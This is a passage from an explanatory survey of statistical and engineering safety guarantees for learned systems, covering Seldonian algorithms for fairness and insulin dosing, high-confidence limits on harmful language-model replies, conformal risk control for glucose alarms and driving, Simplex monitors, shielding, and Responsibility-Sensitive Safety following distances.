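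The researchers then ran a Seldonian regression that used the t method, with a limit of 0.05 on this difference and δ at 5 percent. Three versions gave differences of 0.03 or less, with slightly larger prediction errors overall. Ordinary regression with a penalty reduced the difference to 0.04 when the penalty weight was 1, but left it at 0.26 when the weight was 0.1. A penalty can work about as well if the user finds a good weight.

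This experiment doesn't test the 5 percent failure rate. The researchers predicted each student's grade with a model trained on all the other students, so the 43,303 training runs used almost identical data. Their second experiment is more informative because they drew 250 random training sets of each size and counted how often the resulting models broke a limit when tested on the remaining students.

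The models in the second experiment predicted whether a student's grade point average would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues imposed five definitions of fairness, one at a time. Each compared men and women by their rates of favourable predictions, false positives, false negatives, or both kinds of error. The Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5 percent for every definition and every size of training set. Standard classifiers usually broke the fairness limits. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness, each did the same under at least one definition.

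Part of that comparison is unfair, because Fairness Constraints targets only one of the five definitions and Fairlearn was not designed for all of them. But both methods also often returned unfair models from small training sets when used for their intended definitions, which is better evidence for adding a statistical test.

In exchange for reliability, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no solution from small training sets, and some of the models they did return were less accurate. The limits were also loose, allowing the false positive rates for men and women to differ by up to 20 percentage points, almost as much as the 22-point gap between black and white defendants that ProPublica found for COMPAS. A tighter limit would generally take more data to satisfy.

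Users who can define fairness can also ask for combinations of properties that no model can achieve. In the résumé example, no line can equalise both the average errors and the average predictions, so a Seldonian algorithm should almost always return no solution if the employer demands both. A court that demanded conflicting properties of a risk score should get the same result. But the court couldn't tell from "no solution found" alone whether its demands conflicted or it had too little data.

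UMass Amherst describes related work from 2019 that used real data to predict reoffending and loan repayment under fairness limits. If a court uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, such an algorithm's guarantee covers errors in predicting arrests, not crimes.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The insulin experiment used a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials for testing treatment rules. Most of the results are for one simulated adult. Before each meal, the dosing rule divided the patient's glucose above a target of 108 mg/dL by a correction factor, divided the meal's carbohydrates by a carbohydrate ratio, and added the two results to get the dose. The learning algorithm could adjust the correction factor between 10 and 15 and the carbohydrate ratio between 8.5 and 11.

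The simulated patient used a randomly chosen pair of settings each day to collect data. The algorithm then compared 27 preset options, each a region covering a quarter of the permitted settings, from which the patient would draw new settings at random. Because all the distributions were uniform, importance sampling amounted to averaging the results of the days whose settings fell within the region. After a month, each option had only about eight such days.

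To keep the algorithm simple, the researchers gave it a small, fixed set of 27 options, so they didn't have to split the data. They tested all the options on the same days and made each test stricter by dividing the 5 percent tolerance by 28, for the 27 options and the baseline. This kept the chance of any bound failing to at most 5 percent. They also used a simulation of a similar patient to reduce noise in the estimates.

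The algorithm returned an option only if it was confident that low glucose would not become more common than with the original random settings. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data. None of the returned options made low glucose more common, so the true failure rate in this simulation is probably below 1.5 percent. Without the second simulated patient, the algorithm sometimes failed, but in well under 5 percent of trials.

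The algorithm found some improvements with one month of data, and an improvement in every trial with about five months. An earlier version of the study, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), put the amount of data needed at three to six months.

The conventional learner described earlier used the same estimates but had no safety test. By about 75 days, it made low blood sugar more common in fewer than 5 percent of trials, and the algorithm with the test was also returning new settings frequently. The test therefore had little downside here, and it helped mainly by preventing changes in the early weeks.

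The result is less reassuring because the researchers compared each option with the random mix of settings the patient had used to collect data, and some of those settings caused frequent lows. An option could improve on that mix but still be worse than the single setting a careful doctor would have chosen. A real patient would also have had to use the risky settings while the algorithm gathered its data. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say neither algorithm is ready for clinical use.

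### What "quasi-Seldonian" concedes

Thomas and colleagues call the dosing algorithm Seldonian in the main article but quasi-Seldonian in the supplement. They use the second term when a guarantee depends on assumptions that are reasonable but false. The dosing algorithm uses the t method, which assumes that an average over a limited number of days follows a normal distribution exactly.

This assumption can fail badly when a few days carry most of the weight. Suppose again that the old rule gave the larger dose on one day in 20, and the new rule would give it on 90 percent of days. This time, the larger dose causes lows on 6 percent of days, while the smaller one still causes them on 1.2 percent. The new rule would therefore cause lows on about 5.5 percent of days, which is above the 5 percent limit, so the algorithm should not return it. But the 1,000 records include only about 50 larger-dose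 days. If no more than one of those days has a low, the t bound falls below 5 percent and the algorithm returns the rule. This happens about one time in five, although δ is set at one in 20.

The weights in the published experiment were much more even, so this failure is less likely there. But severe lows are rare, and a small sample can easily contain none. Thomas and colleagues reply that Hoeffding's inequality often needs an impractical amount of data, and that medical researchers routinely use t-tests. They ask designers to state their assumptions clearly. This defence is reasonable for frequent, mild harms, but for rare, severe ones a designer would need to show separately that the t-test's approximation works.

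### Choosing which harm to limit

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not prevent harms that the user never considered. A limit on low glucose, for example, does nothing to prevent high glucose, and a rule that gave no insulin would satisfy the limit. The researchers discouraged such rules by including high glucose in the objective function, but the guarantee doesn't cover high glucose.

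Users can add a separate limit for each harm they think of, and this requires less extra data than one might expect. With ten limits and a tolerance of 5 percent for each, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 50 percent. Reducing each tolerance to 0.5 percent lowers that maximum to 5 percent and makes Hoeffding's margin only a third wider. Thinking of the harms is harder. Uber knew that pedestrians in Tempe crossed mid-block, but it did not include this among the goals its software could assign to pedestrians.

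A harm that the user has named can still go undetected if improvements elsewhere offset it in the average. In the insulin experiment, every minute below 108 mg/dL added a penalty proportional to the squared distance from 108. Glucose of 90 is healthy, but ten hours at that level counted about as much as one hour at 50, which is dangerous. A rule could therefore add an hour at 50 and still pass if it also raised glucose from 90 to 108 for 11 hours. In the simulation, the time spent at or below 70 also fell, so this problem did not arise. Doctors could avoid it by limiting the time below 54 directly, but such lows are rarer and would take longer to measure.

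Group averages have a similar weakness, because a model can have the same average error for men and women while treating older women badly. The user can set a limit for each subgroup, but each subgroup then needs enough data for its own test. With 50 yes-or-no cases in a subgroup, Hoeffding's margin is 17 percentage points. The insulin experiment avoids part of this problem because it concerns one patient at a time. A conventional trial may show that a treatment helps most people without showing that it helps a particular person.

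### New conditions and repeated attempts

Distribution shift undermines this guarantee, as it does any bound calculated from a sample. Suppose a dosing rule causes low blood sugar on 3 percent of ordinary days and 12 percent of days with hard exercise. If the patient exercises hard one day in ten, the overall rate is 3.9 percent. If they start exercising hard every other day, it rises to 7.5 percent.

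A user who knows how conditions will change can correct for the change by weighting the old records, as in importance sampling. Each exercise day would count five times as much, and each ordinary day a little over half as much, which would again widen the bound. In *Fairness guarantees under demographic shift* (2022), Stephen Giguere, Blossom Metevier and colleagues developed a Seldonian method for changes in the make-up of the population. This can help when a risk score is used in a new region with a different mix of people. It is much less clear how to correct for an unexpected change.

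Users can also undermine the guarantee if they get no solution, adjust the model and rerun the test on the same data. This gives harmful models repeated chances to pass, as with the device updates discussed earlier. To preserve the guarantee, users can set the number of attempts in advance, say at 20, and divide the tolerance among them. Hoeffding's inequality then requires twice as much data for the same margin. This works only if users learn that an attempt failed but not by how much. Otherwise, they could tune the next model to the test data.

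A model that passes may also be less than 95 percent likely to be safe. The formula counts "no solution found" as a success, so the 5 percent limit applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return nothing. Suppose 100 hospitals each run it on their own data and only ten get a new dosing rule. Five of those ten rules could be unacceptable without breaking the guarantee. If every available rule is harmful, any rule that passes is a mistake.

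### When there is no solution

An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would technically be Seldonian, because it would never return a harmful model. Thomas and colleagues therefore judge designs partly by how often they return a useful model. They also acknowledge that the framework may not suit problems where somebody has to use a new model even if it fails the test.

This approach works best for improving a system that already runs acceptably. If the algorithm finds no better insulin settings, the patient keeps the old ones. This fallback happens before deployment, so the system doesn't have to detect danger within seconds, as a driverless car must before pulling over. But a company building its first product has no old version to keep, and an old version may be harmful. If Dutch officials had retrained OxRec and required only that errors should not increase, the new version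 could have made as many errors as the one with swapped formulas.

For users with too little data, Thomas and colleagues suggest that designers could weaken the requirement, so that an algorithm avoids only models that a third party could prove harmful from the same data. The algorithm could then always return a model, but this reverses the burden of proof. With ten patient records, hardly anyone could prove that a dosing rule was harmful, so almost any rule would pass.

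### Language models trained on human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. Developers often adjust these models using people's preferences between pairs of replies to the same prompt. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred reply a higher score, and then train the language model to produce replies with high scores.

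In Safe RLHF, a method published in 2023, people judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of a language model's responses separately. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The language model then learns to increase its helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a limit. Safe RLHF provides no statistical guarantee that the finished model will stay below the limit on new prompts.

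Chittepu and colleagues add one. During training, they require the average cost plus a safety margin to stay below the limit. They then run the trained model on held-out prompts, score its replies with the cost model, and use Student's t-distribution to calculate an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no solution and the developer can go back to the original model. They don't need importance sampling because the replies come from the model being tested.

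They tried the method on three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For the smallest, they ran the whole procedure 30 times with resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ at 10 percent. None of the returned models exceeded the cost limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just under the 10 percent target. But trials resampled from one data set aren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a harmful model.

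Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF on a larger model, using five limits on harmfulness. Both methods met the three loosest limits, but only the new method met the two strictest. They ran each comparison only once. In a separate test on 100 prompts, a version of GPT-4 judged the new method's replies less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This suggests that the stricter training helped, although the sample is small and the judge was another language model.

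The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it limits harm only as well as those scores measure it. Because the limit is on the average score, very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If 90 percent of replies scored −10 and the harmful 10 percent scored +20, the average would be −7, which would meet a limit of zero.

Even the meaning of a zero score is doubtful, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, using a formula that depends on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a passing model into a failing one. Safe RLHF gives zero a clearer meaning by adding training terms that push the scores of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out. A developer could instead have people label a fresh sample of replies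 as harmful or harmless and apply the safety test to the share of harmful ones. That would cost more but would bring the guarantee closer to the harm that matters.

The researchers also assume that the prompts in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test. They note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts that were once rare may become common. This assumption is a serious weakness for a public chatbot, because people who want harmful replies will search for prompts that the test missed.

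Thomas co-wrote both the 2019 and the 2025 papers. The experiments in them used existing records, a simulator and small language models, and none measured how often a limit held after an organisation started using a Seldonian algorithm. UMass Amherst describes the algorithms built so far as "surprisingly simple" and invites other researchers to develop versions that need less data.

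## Conformal methods: calibrating a trained model to an error limit

A Seldonian algorithm tests a model before releasing it and returns no model if the test fails. Conformal methods start with a trained model and don't change its parameters. The user adjusts one threshold on the model's output until the error rate on held-out cases is within the chosen limit. A hospital could do this with a glucose forecaster built elsewhere, without access to its internals.

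Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers, such as a short list of diagnoses, and limits how often the set leaves out the true one. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the technique to other kinds of error.

### Setting the threshold

The user needs a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, and a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. With n past cases, conformal risk control chooses the least cautious setting for which

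(n × average loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable average loss. The added 1 stands for the next case. Nobody knows its loss yet, so the rule counts it as a complete failure.

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm that warns patients at least 15 minutes before their glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. A trained model forecasts glucose over the next hour, and the alarm sounds when the lowest forecast value is at or below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes the alarm more cautious. The hospital has the model's forecasts for 499 past low-glucose events that were not used in training, and it sets α at 2 percent.

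The loss is 1 for a missed event and 0 for a caught one. The rule becomes (misses + 1)/500 ≤ 0.02, so the alarm may miss at most 9 of the 499 events. To find the cutoff, the hospital takes the lowest forecast the model made in time for each event and sorts these values from high to low. A cutoff at the tenth-highest value misses the nine events above it and catches the other 490. With fewer than 49 past events, even an alarm that missed none would fail the rule, and the method would use its most cautious setting, in which the alarm sounds constantly.

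### Why the rule works

The rule assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, old and new, is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

If the hospital could see the 500th event in advance, it would choose the lowest cutoff that missed at most 10 of the 500. The new event is equally likely to be any of the 500, so its chance of being a miss would be at most 10 in 500, or 2 percent. In reality, the hospital can't see the new event and assumes it will be a miss, so its cutoff is at least as high. A higher cutoff catches everything that a lower one does, so the chance of a miss stays within 2 percent. This holds even if the forecaster is bad, but the cutoff then has to be very high.

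The last step requires that the loss never rise as caution rises, and ordinary design choices can break this condition. In their study of glucose forecasters, *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) suppressed further alarms for an hour after each one. A high cutoff might then trigger an alarm 70 minutes before a low, and the next could come only 10 minutes before it, which is too late. A lower cutoff might have triggered its first alarm 40 minutes before. The hospital could restore the condition by removing the silent hour, but this would produce more alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose.

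### What the 2 percent averages over

The guarantee is an average over both the possible sets of 499 calibration events and the next event. If the forecasts vary continuously, about 46 percent of possible calibration sets would give an alarm with a true miss rate above 2 percent. For 95 percent of sets, the rate would lie between about 1 and 3.4 percent. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the alarm for years keeps the miss rate that its calibration set produced.

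Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model failed to mark, and the limit, α, was 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it exceeded the limit in many splits.

A high-probability guarantee, like the one behind the Seldonian safety test, limits how often this happens. The hospital could require that at most 5 percent of calibration sets give an alarm that misses more than 2 percent of lows. An exact binomial calculation, like the one in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), then allows only 4 misses among the 499 events instead of 9. It also requires the cases to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.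 With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin would be 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 2 percent limit itself, so no cutoff could pass.

Both guarantees are averages, so neither applies to a particular patient or night. A miss rate of 2 percent overall can be much higher for one group of patients, and a patient whose sensor slips during the night may get no warning.

A new patient can also break exchangeability. In the four clinical trials whose records Namazi and Shakeri used, the median number of lows per patient ranged from 46 to 190, so 499 events might come from only a handful of people. A low in a new patient would not be interchangeable with those events. The hospital would do better to treat each patient as one case and define the loss as the share of that patient's lows that the alarm missed. It would then need at least 49 patients for a 2 percent limit.

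### The cost in false alarms

A limit on missed episodes of low glucose means little without a count of false alarms, because an alarm that sounded constantly would miss none. Namazi and Shakeri set each forecaster's cutoff to give about two false alarms per patient per day, then counted how many lows it caught at least 15 minutes ahead. On average across eight forecasters and the four trials, the alarms caught 49.5 percent of the lows that began within 30 minutes after an insulin bolus and 67.6 percent of the others.

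The best result came from a trial with teenagers and adults, where a forecaster caught 91.6 percent of all lows with about 2.6 false alarms a day. In a trial with children under six, no forecaster caught more than half. Cutting misses to 2 percent with these forecasters would therefore take more than 2.6 false alarms a day, and probably many more. People who get repeated false alarms may stop responding, but the guarantee counts a low as caught if the alarm sounded, even if nobody woke up.

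The hospital could calibrate a separate cutoff for lows after a bolus, because the pump records when it gives one. This would stop good results at other times from offsetting missed lows after a bolus, but the new cutoff would probably cause even more false alarms after meals.

### When the system changes what it meets

If the alarm works, the patient eats sugar and the low never happens. New records will contain few of the lows that the alarm predicted, and many of its successes will look like false alarms. Events from before and after the launch are no longer exchangeable, and recalibrating on the new records without correcting for the alarm's effect could make the alarm worse. An insulin loop has the same problem, since each dose changes the readings that follow.

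*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this problem in self-driving cars and calls it endogenous distribution shift. Engineers may use recordings of a car that drove without a safety margin to calibrate one around the predicted paths of other road users. A car that keeps the margin drives differently, so other drivers react differently and the prediction errors change. The paper proposes collecting new recordings with the margin in force, recalibrating, and repeating until the margin stops changing. Until then, nobody has validated the margin for the car's current behaviour, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

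### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a method for cases where only the system's own choices change. Nobody knows in advance how the world will respond to a new policy, but the developer knows how probable each action is under the old and new policies, and importance sampling needs those probabilities to reweight the old records.

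The method needs a trusted old policy, with an average loss already within α, and records of what happened under it. The new policy can come from any kind of training. The method combines them by giving each action a probability proportional to

min(new probability, β × old probability)

The number β limits how far the mixture can move towards actions that the old policy rarely took. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

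Suppose an old insulin policy gives a small dose on 90 percent of days, a medium dose on 9 percent and a large dose on 1 percent, while a new policy would choose them on 10, 30 and 60 percent. In 1,000 days under the old policy, lows followed 9 of 900 small doses, 3 of 90 medium doses and 2 of 10 large ones. For each β, the method reweights the days to match the mixture, then adds one imaginary day that has the largest weight and ends in a low, much like the added 1 in the rule for the alarm. In this simplified version, the results are:

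| β | Small dose | Medium dose | Large dose | Estimated share of days with a low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 68% | 9% | 5.2% |
| 60 (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 18.0% |

The search starts from the old policy and stops before the first β whose error exceeds the limit. With α at 5 percent, it picks 3 from these values. To use the mixture, the system draws a dose from the new policy and sometimes rejects it and draws again. With β at 3, it keeps every small dose, nine in ten medium doses and one in 20 large doses.

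A larger β doesn't always mean more harm, so the search has to start from the safe end, and the proof for the alarm no longer applies. Prinster and colleagues instead prove that when losses run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record were swapped for another. If ε were 2 percent in the insulin example, the limit would rise from 5 to 6.9 percent. The proof also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation when the policy has changed many times, so the researchers used approximations.

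### An expected loss compared with a high-probability bound

The insulin example also shows how far the result from one set of records can be from the average. Suppose the large dose causes a low on 20 percent of days. There is about a 10 percent chance that ten such days would include no lows. The method would then raise β to about 20 and give the large dose on a third of days, and the true rate of lows would be about 8.5 percent. An expected-loss guarantee permits this if other sets of records lead to safer choices.

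A high-probability bound with a 5 percent tolerance would not permit a failure that happens one time in ten, but it requires much more evidence. On the original records, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify even the old policy at a 5 percent limit, because adding its margin of 3.9 points to the observed 1.4 percent gives 5.3 percent. The average is a sensible target for a developer choosing among thousands of cheap experiments, but it is harder to defend for a single dosing rule that one patient will use for months.

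Prinster and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They split the answers into separate claims, kept those above a confidence threshold, and set limits on the share of kept claims that could be false. For this experiment, they used their extended version of conformal risk control rather than a mixture of policies. This method stayed within every limit they tried and kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

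The researchers tested the policy method itself on choosing training data and on designing sequences. In the first task, a program picked new records from three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use, and had to avoid records they had marked as off limits. The method kept violations at the 20 percent target, and in some cases the resulting model predicted better than one trained without the limit. In the second task, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Limits somewhat above 60 percent gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

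These tolerances suit experiments in which a failure only wastes an attempt. They would be too loose for insulin dosing, and a limit of 1 or 2 percent would generally need far more records. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the mix of situations stays the same. Their weights correct for a change in the doses, for example, but not for a change in the patients.

### Measured coverage in driving and medicine

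In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured conformal guarantees on 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. They predicted where each vehicle would be six seconds later by assuming it kept its speed and heading. They drew a circle around each predicted position, sized to contain the true position 90 percent of the time.

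Over 1,000 trials, each calibrated on 1,000 paths, the circles contained the true position 90.1 percent of the time on average, but only 55 percent of the calibration sets produced circles that reached 90 percent. Versions of the method designed to reach 90 percent with high probability for a single calibration set raised the average radius from 24 metres to between 24.8 and 26.8 metres. This is a small increase because 1,000 cases are plenty for a 10 percent limit. Even a 24-metre radius gives a circle 48 metres across, which is too wide to help a car choose a lane, because calibration measures a poor predictor's errors without reducing them.

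The guarantee held when the city changed, because errors in Boston and Singapore were almost the same size. It failed when Long and colleagues calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning. Coverage fell to 66.9 percent, so about one in three turning vehicles fell outside their circles instead of one in ten. Methods that allow for a shift brought coverage back above 90 percent with radii of 30 to 37 metres, but the user has to specify in advance how large the shift could be.

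Calibration failed much more severely in a medical test. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect kidney disease on records from a hospital in India and calibrated them to include the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time. They included it for between 80 and 98 percent of held-out patients from the same hospital, but for only 21 to 25 percent of 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The test was unusually harsh, because the disease was much rarer among the Boston patients and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing and were filled in with typical Indian values. One model still gave exactly one diagnosis for every Boston patient, so a doctor would have seen no sign of doubt in its output.

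## Limits outside the model: distance rules, run-time monitors and proofs

Seldonian and conformal guarantees come from data, so they can fail when conditions change. Engineers can instead leave the learned model unproven and add a simpler check on its actions before they are carried out. The check blocks any action that could cause harm, however the model arrived at it. The dose cap in an insulin pump is a check of this kind, and it needs only a fixed number. Whether a car can safely speed up depends on what is around it, so its check also needs a description of what could happen next.

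*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, explains that external limits are meant to restrict what the learned controller is allowed to do, not to make the controller itself verifiable. Realistic learned systems still cannot be fully verified.

### A monitor and a backup

Engineers call the standard arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller with lower performance, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

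Suppose a learned controller operates the inlet valve of a 10-litre water tank. Each minute it either opens the valve or leaves it closed. Once opened, the valve stays open for two minutes and adds 3 litres a minute. People draw either nothing or 1 litre each minute, and the controller can't predict which. The tank must not overflow, and people must always get the water they want.

The backup is a simple rule that opens the valve at 2 litres or below and otherwise keeps it closed. An engineer can check it by hand at every level. Opening at 2 litres raises the level to 8 at most, and staying closed at 3 litres lowers it to 2 at worst. The system then works like this:

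1. With 5 litres in the tank, the learned controller proposes to open the valve.
2. The monitor calculates the worst case. If nobody draws water, the tank will hold 8 litres after one minute and 11 after two, which is an overflow.
3. The monitor rejects the proposal and gives control to the backup, which keeps the valve closed.
4. People draw the level down to 4 litres. Opening the valve would now bring it to 10 at most, so the monitor can return control to the learned controller.

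Developers can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the proof, because the proof never depended on it.

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe a version that can return control to the neural network and that retrains the network while the system runs. They tested it on problems that included a ground rover among obstacles and a neural controller for an artificial pancreas.

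A monitor for a vehicle has to consider many more possibilities. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor calculates the set of positions the car could reach. It switches to the safety controller if that set touches an obstacle or overlaps the set for another vehicle. Choosing when to switch is the hardest part of the design, because the monitor must leave the safety controller enough time to prevent a crash without switching so readily that the learned controller hardly ever drives.

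Engineers don't always have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. A monitor can, for example, check a complete plan for returning to safety before it allows each new action, and keep the last plan that passed in reserve. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

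With any of these methods, the backup has to suit every situation where it might take over. Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for Cruise's cars after many collisions, but in one case the car dragged a woman who was underneath it. The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If the tank's gauge reads 4 litres when the tank holds 5, the monitor will allow an overflow.

Adding a second copy of a learned sensor system may not help, because both copies can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. It also extends the Simplex arrangement from control to perception.

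### Shielding

A program trained by reinforcement learning might have to overflow the tank many times before it learns not to. A shield blocks dangerous actions during training as well as in use.

For the tank, a computer can calculate the shield in advance:

1. An engineer writes a model of every result that each action could have.
2. The computer marks the failures, such as a level above 10 litres.
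3. It marks every state from which no choice of action is sure to avoid a marked state. For example, it marks 8 litres with the valve stuck open for another minute.
4. It repeats the third step until it finds no more states to mark.
5. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

The resulting shield requires the valve to open at 0 litres, permits either action from 1 to 4, and requires the valve to stay closed from 5 upwards. Opening at 5 litres does no harm in the first minute, but nothing can then prevent an overflow in the second. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise defines a safe state as one from which the controller has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does.

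*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, which at 5 litres contains only "closed". A post-posed shield lets the learner choose, then replaces "open" with "closed". Developers can add a post-posed shield to a model they have already trained.

Both kinds depend on the engineer's model of the tank. If the valve really adds 4 litres a minute, the shield will still allow it to open at 4 litres, and the level could reach 12.

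In some environments, no action is completely safe. A shield can then limit the probability of harm, as in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In one of the paper's test environments, a program has to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. The software automatically generates a model of the grid and calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching the lava. The user then chooses a threshold for the shield.

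This is convenient because the grid is a computer program, so the model can match it exactly, but nobody has such a program for a city street. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. The tank has 11 levels and a valve, but a system with 20 variables that each take ten values has 10²⁰ states.

### A safe following distance

For some driving situations, a formula can replace the search through states. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

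In "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that test mileage could never provide enough evidence of safety, because showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles. They doubted that simulation could provide it either. A simulator may predict crashes accurately for one version of the software but miss those that happen when the next version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers.

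RSS formalises five common-sense rules, and the simplest is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the front car brakes suddenly. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that time. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

where:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
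- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards;
- b_max is the strongest braking that the front car will apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the answer is negative, the safe gap is zero.

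Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is at most 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The gap must then be

20 + 1.5 + 23²/8 − 20²/16 = 62.6 metres

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the third term shrinks and the gap falls to 40.6 metres. Other assumptions also make a large difference:

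| Assumption changed from the first example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 40.6 m |
| Response time is 0.5 seconds | 43.2 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. A stopped car must stay still until the gap is safe.

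Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that, if their assumptions hold, a car that makes the proper response whenever the gap becomes unsafe never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the formula leaves just enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies the next time it shrinks. The car can handle each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic.

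Researchers have since checked parts of this reasoning with formal methods. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other, on the assumption that a car has to stop and change gear to go from one case to the other.

### What the distance rule leaves out

The proof doesn't show that the chosen values are correct. In the first example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A rear car that kept the prescribed 62.6 metres could hit it at about 6 m/s (14 mph). If the front car braked at 8 m/s² but worn brakes limited the rear car to 3 m/s², the rear car could hit it at 11.5 m/s (26 mph). Neither collision would contradict the theorem, because each involves a false assumption.

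More cautious values make the guarantee more reliable but the car less useful. If a car assumed that every vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it would leave such large gaps that traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, and suggest different ones for wet or icy roads. The choice is then public, much like the stated limit on harm in a Seldonian algorithm.

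The formula also uses speeds and distances that come from the self-driving car's perception software, which is often learned. If the car in front is travelling at 10 m/s but the software estimates 20, the self-driving car will keep a distance of 62.6 metres when it needs 81.4. If the software doesn't detect the car in front, it can't apply the formula.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system fails in one hour out of 30,000, both would fail together in about one hour out of a billion, so validating each one takes far less data than validating a single system to the billion-hour standard. But this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at once. Redundant detection would also not have helped much in Tempe, where the sensors detected the pedestrian but the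 software predicted her path wrongly.

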